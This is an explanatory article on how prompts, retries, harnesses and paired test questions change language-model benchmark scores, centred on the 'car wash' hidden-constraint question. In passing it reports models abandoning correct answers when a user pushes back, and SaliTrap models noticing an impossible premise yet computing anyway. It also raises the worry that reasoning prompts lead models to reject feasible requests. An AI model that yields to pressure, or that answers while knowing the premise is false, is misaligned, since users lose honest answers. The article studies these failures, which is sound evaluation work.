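| More thinking time | Room to write out reasoning | It can reach the answer, but not always at once |
| A general instruction to reason | A request that would fit any question | It can reason its way to the answer but may not start without being asked |
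| A structure for reasoning | Steps to fill in, which would fit most questions | It already has the facts it needs and can combine them |
| Relevant facts | Details such as where the car is | It can draw the conclusion once it has those details |
| The constraint itself | The fact that decides the answer | It can apply a fact that someone points out |
| A leading question | An objection to the wrong answer | It can follow the objection, or it gives way when challenged |

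Help that supplies less of the answer can raise the score more. In one experiment with the car wash question, making the model state its task gave it no new facts but helped much more than telling it where the car was.

### Another attempt, or more time to think

A second attempt can show that a failure was bad luck. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being right on each attempt, as GPT-5 seemed to have on the car wash question, it has a 97 percent chance of being right at least once in three attempts. Retries do little for a model that is reliably wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 of Jo's trials with the bare question, so its true success rate was probably below 14 percent. Retries also make a model that is guessing look more capable than it is, just as extra wordings do.

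Taking the most common of several answers avoids the guessing problem, but on a two-option question it helps only if the model is right more often than wrong. With five attempts, a majority vote turns a 70 percent success rate into 84 percent and a 30 percent rate into 16 percent. Voting works better in arithmetic, where wrong answers tend to scatter over many numbers, so the right answer can be the most common without being the majority. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model, rose from 43.0 percent with one chain of thought to 70.1 percent with a vote over several.

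Repeated attempts also force evaluators to decide what counts as passing. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first in a series from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o 100 times each. GPT-4o passed about 47 percent of the questions if a pass meant being right in most attempts, 36 percent if it meant at least 90 right answers, and 30 percent if every answer had to be right. (The researchers set the temperature to zero, but answers still varied. Small rounding differences between runs on the provider's hardware may be the reason.)

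Meincke and colleagues note that GPT-4o did not do significantly better than random guessing under the strictest standard, which requires a correct answer on all 100 attempts at a question. That comparison is misleading because they took 25 percent as the guessing rate. That rate is right for a single attempt with four options, but a guesser would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

More thinking time has had mixed results on questions with a hidden constraint. In Opper's car wash test, the reasoning version of Grok-4-1 did far better than the non-reasoning version. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, found little effect on a wider set of questions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 100 everyday scenarios from the Heuristic Override Benchmark, with thinking budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy stayed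 within 5 points of the models' ordinary scores, and a larger budget made almost no further difference.

Models already answer most of these scenarios correctly, which left little room for improvement. A thinking budget is also only an upper limit, and a model may use far less on a question about an everyday errand. So thinking could still help a lot on the few scenarios a model usually gets wrong, as it seems to have done for Grok.

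### Telling a model to reason

The best-known instruction of this kind is "Let's think step by step". In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added it to questions, let the model write out its reasoning, then sent the question and reasoning back and asked for the final answer. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K.

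The sentence contains nothing about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems it got right. Eight solved examples that gave only the answers helped much less, raising the MultiArith score to 33.8 percent, while eight with written-out reasoning raised it to 93.0 percent. The size of these gains depends partly on the baseline prompt, which led the model to answer immediately, and few people use a chatbot that way now.

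The instruction did not help with common-sense questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, it appeared to rise from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But 12.7 percent is far below what random guessing would score, so many of the baseline replies probably contained no readable "yes" or "no". When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer in a different form, accuracy was 54.3 percent without the instruction and 52.3 percent with it.

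Li, Krishnan and Padman tried a step-by-step instruction on ten recent models with their everyday scenarios and found an average gain of 1.2 points. The 2022 experiment also found no real gain on everyday questions, so these results don't show that the instruction has stopped working because models now reason without being asked, though that may be true of arithmetic.

Many guides also recommend giving the model a role, such as "math teacher". In Jo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still got 0 out of 20 answers right when a system prompt made it an expert adviser. Jo's later paper reprints the role text together with the structure described below. The role text tells the model to "think through problems carefully and consider all relevant factors". If the trials with the role alone used the same words, as the design implies, a general request for careful thought had no effect on this question.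 The fourth Wharton report reached a similar conclusion about roles across a range of models. Meincke told Penn Today, the university's news site, that people used to assume roles would help a great deal, "but it matters less today."

The first Wharton report shows why a prompt that helps on one question may not help overall. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o scored 61 points higher on one question with one opening, and 63 points higher on a different question with the other. At least 20 of the 198 questions showed a difference with a p-value below 0.01, when chance alone would produce about two. Over the whole set these differences cancelled out, and neither opening was significantly better for GPT-4o.

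Telling the models how to format their answers did have a consistent effect. Without that instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by about 9 percentage points, and the share for the smaller GPT-4o mini fell by 12. The share they got right in most attempts hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made the models' answers steadier without enabling them to answer more questions.

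### A structure works better than the facts

Jo is an independent researcher who builds InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate had answered "drive" to the car wash question while other assistants answered "walk", and Jo wanted to find out which part of its prompt was responsible. Jo tested the parts separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials for each prompt.

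One part was the STAR structure, borrowed from advice to job candidates. The model had to describe the situation, the task, the action that would achieve it and the result. Another part gave facts about the user, Sarah, who is at home with her 2022 Honda Civic in the driveway. The last was a simulated set of retrieved notes, which mentioned that the car needed a wash after a road trip. Whenever the model failed, Jo asked a leading question, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

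| Prompt | Right at first | Failures corrected by the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 of 20 | 95% |
| Role | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Role and facts | 6 of 20 | 100% |
| Role and structure | 17 of 20 | 67% |
| Role, structure and facts | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Everything, including the notes | 20 of 20 | No failures |

The facts did help, since a difference of six right answers to none would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials after reading where the car was, so missing information about the car's location was not the main problem. The structure contains no facts about cars, so the 17 right answers Sonnet 4.5 gave with it are better evidence that the model already had the knowledge it needed.

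Jo thinks the task step made the difference. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it wrote about getting the person there. Because a model predicts each word from the text before it, a task statement about the car makes "drive" a more likely conclusion. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it, because a model that was already likely to answer "drive" would also be more likely to mention the car when it described the task. Writing the task statement for the model, and varying whether it is about the car or the person, would test the explanation directly.

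The smaller differences in the table are too slight to interpret. Jo attributes 10 points to the facts and another 5 to the notes once the structure is in place, and calls both necessary for perfect reliability. Those gains are only two trials and one trial, respectively. Even the full difference between 17 and 20 right answers would arise by chance in about 23 percent of such experiments.

The results also depended on how replies were scored. Jo's first scoring program searched each reply for "walk" and "drive" and found no right answers under any prompt, because most replies mentioned both. The published counts come from a second program that looked for phrases making a recommendation.

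### The same structure inside a longer prompt

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, moved the structure into InterviewMate's production prompt, which had more than 60 lines, including rules about style, length and the use of exact numbers. The original test prompt had about ten lines. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short prompt gave 100 right answers in 100 trials. The two versions of the long prompt, which differed only in the user profile, gave 0 and 6 right answers out of 20.

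Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. In one manual test, Sonnet 4.6 opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, wrote that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving.

But the other results suggest that this was not the usual reason for failure. If the model had been reasoning correctly after committing to "walk", its wrong replies should often have mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies did. With the second, seven did, but only two of those recommended driving, so four of the six right answers did not mention the reason. In most trials the model seems not to have used the structure usefully. The prompt also told it to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which left little room for four steps of reasoning.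 Jo did not test the long prompt with any of these instructions removed, so the cause is still unknown.

The follow-up also has no trial of Sonnet 4.6 with the bare question. Jo concludes from the rise in score from 85 to 100 percent that the newer model makes better use of the structure, but Sonnet 4.6 may have been better at the question with or without it. Its thinking mode was also off in every trial, because setting the temperature disables it.

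The follow-up shows that a prompt can work perfectly in a short test and fail in a product. Jo withdrew the earlier suggestion that the first experiment explained InterviewMate's success. Each study covers only one question and one model.

The benefit of such structures looks much smaller in tests with more questions and models. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested two similar prompts, one asking the model to list the preconditions of an action and the other asking it to break down the goal. Across ten models, accuracy on the 100 scenarios rose by an average of 3.8 points. Llama 4's accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points with every reasoning prompt they tried.

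These results are compatible with Jo's. Sonnet 4.5 never answered the bare car wash question correctly, so it could gain up to 100 points, whereas Llama 4 was already right on 79 percent of the scenarios and could gain at most 21. A structure may help a model answer the few questions it reliably fails and still barely change its average score. Someone choosing a prompt for a product should expect an effect closer to the average than to Jo's 85 points.

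### Stating the constraint

The next kind of help is to state the hidden constraint. A higher score then shows that the model can apply the constraint, but some of the gain may come from having any extra sentence in the prompt. Li, Krishnan and Padman controlled for this by comparing a sentence that stated the constraint with a neutral one of similar length in the same place. Scores were higher with the constraint than with the neutral sentence by 29 points for Llama 4, 27 for Qwen3-32B and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B, but only 2 for Gemini 3 Pro.

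The paper interprets Gemini's small gap to mean that a hint can appear to help a model when any added text would have done the same. The gap could also be small because the model answered nearly everything correctly without the constraint.

Six models were also tested with a hint that became more explicit over four stages. Accuracy rose at every stage for every model, while neutral sentences changed it by no more than 4 points. The hint first beat the neutral sentences by more than 10 points at the second or third stage, depending on the model. A vague reminder therefore helped little, and models needed a fairly direct one.

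Wu and colleagues used similar hints with SaliTrap, their benchmark of impossible requests. Even the best model failed almost half the time on this benchmark. In one request, a landscaper has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. The sand would pour out of the funnel, so a model passes only if it identifies this problem and declines to do the calculation.

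Because the researchers kept only items that caused failures, the rates don't apply to ordinary requests. They tried each draft on a model drawn from a pool of four, and when the model spotted the trap, they had another model disguise it better. This selection probably lowered the scores of the four pool models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) relative to the other eight of the 12 models tested, so comparisons between models also need care.

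In many failures, the model identified the problem early and then did the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues retested all such cases from four models in three ways. They warned the model that the premise might be impossible, told it that the question was a trap, or removed the story and asked only about the underlying fact.

| Model | Noticed but complied, share of all items | Corrected by the warning | Corrected when told of the trap | Corrected when asked about the fact |
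|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.4% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.1% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

Telling the model about the trap or asking it for the fact corrected more than 90 percent of these cases. This is Wu and colleagues' main evidence for their view that the failures are failures of elicitation. They are surely right about the cases they re-tested, but the original answers already showed this, because the model had pointed out the problem in them. The researchers did not re-test the cases that are in real doubt, where the model never raised the problem or raised it only after it had started calculating. Those cases make up nearly four-fifths of DeepSeek-R1's failures and about three-quarters of Claude's.

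The question about the fact may also have been too easy. According to the paper, it stated the impossibility, such as that a slotted spoon cannot hold water, and asked whether the statement was true. A model could pass by agreeing. The re-test also didn't repeat the original prompt unchanged, and models might have answered some of the cases correctly on a second attempt without any hint.

A more practical experiment put a general instruction before every request in the benchmark. The best of three instructions told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions could do the job, and to stop if they could not. It raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9 to 57.4 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 percent.

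The instruction that set out the check as numbered steps did worst, although it was the most explicit. GLM-5.1 scored 43.8 percent with it, yet the share of requests in which it carried out the task without a timely objection fell from 27.1 to 0.2 percent. So in most of its remaining failures, GLM-5.1 must have said that the task was impossible and done it anyway. Wu and colleagues suggest that a rigid format can lead a model to give a verdict as a formality, with no effect on the rest of its response. The same problem could affect Jo's result, because a model can fill in the steps of a structure without acting on them.

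Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the experiment can't measure how often these instructions would lead a model to reject a feasible request. This is a serious gap because the reasoning prompts in Li, Krishnan and Padman's study made models apply constraints that were no longer there.

### A leading question

Jo's follow-up question, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", contains nearly the whole answer. After seeing it, Sonnet 4.5 corrected 95 percent of its failures on the bare question and all of its failures on prompts that added only a role or facts. This shows that the model could recognize the objection once the user had made it, but it is weak evidence that the model could have found the objection itself.

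It may also show less than that, because models often change an answer when a user challenges it. Jo challenged only wrong or unclear answers, so an evaluator would also need to challenge right ones, for instance by asking why anyone would drive such a short distance. If the model then switched to walking, its corrections would be weak evidence of what it understood. Jo acknowledges that the original challenge was a leading question and suggests "Are you sure?" as a neutral alternative.

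The leading question worked less well when the model had used the structure, correcting only two of the four failures. Jo attributes this to the model having already written a complete argument for walking, which it had to contradict to change its answer. Four failures is a small sample, although a gap this large between them and the other 54 would arise by chance only about once in a hundred experiments. The failures that remained after such effective help may also have been unusual to begin with.

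### Changing the harness

A harness can change a score without adding any information about the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

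In the standard harness, the model has to select what to write in its notes, which it carries through the game. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
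| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely quoted scores are the best from each harness, 62.7 percent in the standard one and 99.9 percent in the one with OpenAI's features, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 percent, so the harness alone accounts for a difference of about 36 points. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal in the standard harness, though low effort did worse than none, and changed the score by only about 3 points in the other. The run with OpenAI's features also cost less at maximum effort, about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the standard one.

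OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation two months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in this result, since it sells the service that provides these settings and the post recommends using them. But ARC Prize's own results with Astra suggest the same thing.

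The harness with OpenAI's features gives the model no facts about the games and only preserves what it has already worked out. Astra's 98.6 percent is therefore good evidence of what it can do, and better evidence than a similar score reached with hints. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier moves. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a harness that discards a model's reasoning could make the model look safer than it is.

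The standard harness is still useful because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. If each company supplied its own harness, a difference in scores could come from the model or from the software around it. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system should be able to manage with its own notes. It now publishes both scores with labels. In a third set-up, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze-solving and planning programs. Those results measure the model and its tools together, and ARC Prize treats them separately because the human testers had no such tools.

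Repeating a score without naming the harness can make progress look faster than it was. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's score came from the harness with OpenAI's features and Sol's from the standard one, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

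## Does a right answer show that the model noticed what matters?

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have noticed that the car has to be there, or it may favour driving in all such questions. The gift-card question described earlier distinguishes these two cases, because only a model that noticed why the car was needed should switch to walking.

Li and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They call a question Active when the hidden constraint applies and Removed when an edit has taken it away. Let $p_A$ be how often a model picks the constraint's action (here, driving) on Active questions, and $p_R$ how often it picks the same action on Removed ones. Selectivity is the difference:

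$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always drives has $p_A = p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is zero. A model that always walks or tosses a coin also has a selectivity of zero. Only a model that switches every time scores 1. Medical statisticians use the same formula, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests. A test that comes back positive for everybody catches every case of the disease, but it is worthless because it can't distinguish sick people from healthy ones.

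On Removed questions the right answer is the other action, so accuracy there is $1 - p_R$. Balanced accuracy is the average over the two kinds of question:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}.$$

A benchmark with only Active questions reports $p_A$. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it shows how far that ordinary score overstates the model:

$$p_A - \frac{1 + p_A - p_R}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}.$$

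Here $p_R$ is how often the model applies the constraint when it is absent, and $1 - p_A$ is how often it misses the constraint when it is present. The overstatement is half the difference between these two rates. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint ($p_A = 1.00$), but it picked the constraint's action in 18.4 percent of its answers to Removed questions ($p_R = 0.184$). Its ordinary accuracy of 100 percent therefore overstates its balanced accuracy of 90.8 percent by 9.2 points.

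The gap can also be negative. A model that misses constraints more often than it over-applies them will score lower on an ordinary benchmark than on a balanced one, so we need data to tell whether ordinary benchmarks overstate how well real models perform.

### Building pairs that differ in one fact

HOB, an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, already had Removed versions of its questions, but the rewrites changed too much. The rewritten gift-card question adds a friend's birthday and drops a road trip, and the two versions of a HOB question differ in length by ten words on average. If a model changes its answer, any of those differences could be the reason.

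CORE-100 contains 100 everyday scenarios, rebuilt under stricter rules. Each has an Active version and a Removed version that differ by one edit and by at most two words in length, with the same goal and the same two options. Five trained raters judged each version, and a scenario was kept only if at least four chose the action the constraint calls for in the Active version and at least four chose the other action in the Removed version. No rater saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. Two auditors then confirmed that only the intended fact had changed.

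Everyday questions with one clearly right answer were hard to write, and only 54 of the first 100 candidates passed. The researchers dropped one scenario because many jewellery shops do replace watch batteries, and another because household bleach does work in a swimming pool. HOB's car wash scenario is also on the exclusion list, with a note that it failed validation after one rewrite. The note doesn't specify whether the raters disagreed about washing the car, the gift card, or some other part of the scenario.

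In July 2026 Li and colleagues asked each of ten models every question seven times. They had preregistered the analysis, fixing it in writing beforehand so that they could not later pick whichever method gave the most striking result. They logged five later amendments. One cut the number of auditors from five to two, and another lowered the standard for how natural a question had to sound.

### All ten models look better than they are

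The table derives selectivity and balanced accuracy from the accuracy that Li and colleagues report for each version.

| | $p_A$ (ordinary accuracy) | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 93.8% | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 92.2% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 91.3% | 8.0 |
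| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 90.8% | 9.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 89.8% | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 85.7% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 82.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 81.9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 80.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 93.4% | 3.1 |

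Every model's ordinary accuracy is 4 to 11 points higher than its balanced score. The two scores also rank the models differently. Opus 4.6 falls from first place to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 has a higher ordinary score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much cheaper open-weight model, but a slightly lower balanced score. With only 100 pairs, each selectivity score has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the order of the top five is uncertain, although Llama 4 Scout is clearly last.

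Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scores higher than the human raters, and its lead of less than one point is effectively a tie. A fair comparison would need new raters, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios, which inflates the human figure. The four-out-of-five rule alone guarantees the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6.

Using models to check the questions creates the opposite bias. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. If the models that validate the pairs prefer the same sentences as the models being tested, validation removes the pairs that models get wrong.

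### What the repeated answers mean

Li and colleagues also compared each model's most common answers to the two versions of a scenario. Opus 4.6 switched its answer correctly in 81 of the 100 pairs and chose the constraint's action in both versions of the other 19. In those 19 pairs, its right answer to the Active question is no evidence that it used the constraint, because it gave the same answer without the constraint. All ten models chose the constraint's action in both versions more often than they missed it.

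A model that repeats the action hasn't necessarily overlooked the constraint either. The two versions differ by fewer than three tokens on average, so a model may notice the constraint in the Active version and still mistake the Removed version for the same familiar question, as models did with the edited riddles. The Removed questions also sounded less natural to the raters, and that oddness may itself make a model cautious. They averaged 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 for naturalness in the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the Active questions.

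The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Someone who walks to the car wash without the car has wasted the trip, while driving there for a gift card wastes only a little petrol. Balanced accuracy counts both errors equally, which suits a measure of whether the model tells the two situations apart. A company that cares about harm to its customers might want to weight them differently.

A low selectivity can mean more than one thing too, because selectivity reflects an influence only when it changes the answer. In the distance sweeps, Qwen3-4B favoured walking 10 metres both for a car wash and for a coffee, so its selectivity on that pair would be about zero, although the constraint clearly affected its score.

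In CORE-100, models over-apply every type of constraint about equally often, with $p_R$ between 0.19 and 0.28, but they miss one type much more often than the others. When some object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, the models picked the right action 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 92 to nearly 100 percent for the other types. Only 16 scenarios are of this type, but the difference is too large to be chance. In one, which asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 scenarios right, while GPT-5.4 scored 47 percent and Llama 4 Scout scored 28 percent.

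The forced-choice format limits all of these results. A model had to pick one of two options, which let software read the answer reliably, but in a real conversation it could ask where the car is or say that either option would do. The questions are also all in English. Claude drafted them, but this gave no obvious advantage to the two Claude models, which came fourth and sixth.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

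If a prompt makes a model more likely to choose the action the constraint calls for on every question, its score on Active questions will rise even though it is no better at noticing constraints. Testing the prompt on both versions guards against mistaking the higher score for better noticing.

Li and colleagues tested four models with three different instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal, and break the goal into steps or resources. Selectivity improved by more than chance could explain in only one of the 12 preregistered comparisons, where breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04 from an already high level. The estimated effect was negative in six of the 12.

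A significance test has to account for the number of comparisons, because one in 20 will look significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 even if no prompt has any effect. The correction Li and colleagues used multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. R1's p-value rises from 0.0032 to 0.038, which is still significant. The second-smallest p-value, for a loss of 0.056 by GPT-OSS-120B, rises from 0.0102 to 0.11, which is not.

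When asked to list conditions, GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate on Active questions as before, but it over-applied constraints 4.9 points more often. An evaluator who tested only Active questions would have called the prompt harmless. A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. The researchers kept this instruction out of the 12 because it hints at the comparison itself. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's score on Active questions but cut the model's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

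The instruction to list conditions had looked much better on HOB. There, the share of all prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right ten times out of ten rose from 51.2 to 57.8 percent. Li and colleagues call this misleading, because the score on Active questions fell from 66.9 to 57.0 while the score on Removed ones rose from 28.4 to 58.2. They are right that the total hid a loss, but by their own paired standard, losing about 10 points on Active questions and gaining about 30 on Removed ones is an improvement. GPT-5.4 gained on both types of question in HOB but lost selectivity with the same instruction on CORE-100. The benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and the researchers can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. It is still unclear whether listing conditions helps, and each instruction was tested in only one wording.

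Few other prompt experiments include Removed questions. Jo tested the STAR structure only on the car wash question, so the gain could in principle reflect a shift towards recommending driving, though the model's descriptions of its task make that less likely. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* checks for this more directly by also counting the replies that name the constraint. That check is easy to run, but a model may use a reason without stating it, or state one that did not affect its answer.

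### A grader told to look for the constraint

Evaluators who use a model as a judge may tell it what each question tests. When questions come in pairs, it is easy to use the same description for both versions of a scenario. Li and colleagues tested the effect of doing this by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 replies whose answers software had already extracted.

In one set-up, the judge received the question, the right answer and the reply, and it agreed with the software on all 480 replies. In the other, it also received the Active version's constraint, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", and was told which answer was the tempting mistake. It then marked 95 of the 96 correct replies to Removed questions as wrong, though it still agreed with the software on all 360 replies to the other versions. An evaluator who trusted those marks would have concluded that the models over-applied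 the constraint in 99 percent of replies to Removed questions, when the true figure was 20 percent.

The judge was following bad instructions, since the note described an error that the Removed question no longer contained. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how evaluators should brief a judge than about whether GPT-5.4 can grade. A perfect score on the Active questions did not reveal the problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in open-ended factual questions. It examined 26 answers that were wrong according to the official key but that human annotators judged correct. Model judges that had only the key gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

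### Contrast sets and CheckList

Linguists have long compared pairs of words that differ in one sound to find out whether speakers use that difference to tell words apart. Researchers borrowed the idea to test language software well before chatbots.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which adapts software testing to language models and has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple questions about one skill. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the answer, like the typos and paraphrases in Brittlebench. A directional test makes an edit that should change the answer in a known way, as an Active and Removed pair does. One such test changed a name in only one question of each pair, so that the two could no longer be duplicates. Two models that were about 91 percent accurate on the ordinary test for duplicates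 failed 35 and 30 percent of these cases.

In the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to the questions in ten existing benchmarks, usually so that the right answer changed. The edited versions of a question form its contrast set. The researchers counted a model as consistent on a set only if it got the original and every edited version right. On a benchmark of film reviews, a model scored 93.8 percent on the original test and 84.2 percent on the edited reviews, and was consistent on 77.8 percent of the sets. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, a model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and was consistent on 39.0 percent of the sets. The researchers also took part of the test themselves, using edits that others had written, and did about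 as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals, so harder questions don't explain the model's lower score on those reviews.

One of their examples closely resembles the model that always drives. The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A program that analyses sentence structure was consistent on only 17.3 percent of such sets. Gardner and colleagues think it had a fixed preference for one word or the other and largely ignored the rest of the phrase.

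A model that guesses at random gets both halves of a pair right a quarter of the time, so its consistency is 25%, but its selectivity is zero. On CORE-100 the two scores are nearly the same, because models almost never got a pair exactly backwards. Recent studies use both ideas. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), on detecting misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, gives credit for a pair only if the model labels both halves correctly.

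A paired test is even more informative if it predicts a specific wrong answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) changes one detail in each of 67 problems so that the usual method gives a particular wrong number. It counts a model as having wrongly used that method only if all the model's results are within 2 percent of that number, which separates using the wrong method from making arithmetic errors. Another approach is to have the model write the edit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical questions that is unrelated to CheckList, six models tried to change a case in a small, plausible way so that a different answer became correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. The most common fault was a plausible change that left the original answer correct. Writing such a change is harder than switching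 answers, so a model that fails at it may still respond correctly when someone else changes the case.

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". Failing a pair shows that a model does not track the fact that changed, at least in that wording, but a model that passes may be tracking something else that changed along with it. For example, a model that has learned to recommend walking whenever a gift card comes up would pass the car wash pair, and only a pair without a gift card would expose this shortcut.

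## What can an evaluator conclude from a wrong answer?

Gardner and colleagues treat a failed pair as informative and a passed one as inconclusive. Early users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, often argued the reverse. That July, the writer Gwern (2020) noted that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. A blog post from the same month, *GPT-3* (2020), argues that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

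These views conflict less than they seem to. A failed pair is evidence only about the wording the model received, while Gwern's remark is about whether the model would do better with some other wording.

The first half of his remark holds when the answer is hard to guess. If a model decodes a long cipher correctly even once, it must have some way of decoding it or have seen the answer before. One right answer to a two-option question like the car wash question proves much less.

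The second half is too strong if it means that failures are no evidence at all. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that a model has some ability, and that each new prompt would bring the ability out with probability $q$ if it exists. If a model without the ability always fails, then after $n$ failed prompts the probability that the model has it is

$$P(\text{able}\mid n\text{ failures}) = \frac{\pi(1-q)^n}{\pi(1-q)^n + 1-\pi}.$$

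With $\pi = 0.5$ and $q = 0.3$, one failure lowers the probability only from 50 to 41 percent, while ten failures lower it to under 3 percent. But the formula assumes that the prompts fail independently. If all ten run in a harness that deletes the model's notes, they share a fault, and the ten failures may provide little more evidence than one.

There is also the practical objection to Gwern's argument that a capability is worth less to a user who doesn't know the prompt it needs. Someone who keeps rewording a question until the answer is right must already have the right answer or a way to check it. Most people asking in earnest have neither, so they get whatever their first wording produces.

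### Nonsense questions

In his June 2022 Economist article *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist describes how he and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 absurd questions. Asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, GPT-3 answered 13 October 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter concludes that GPT-3 has no concepts and "has no idea that it has no idea" what it is talking about.

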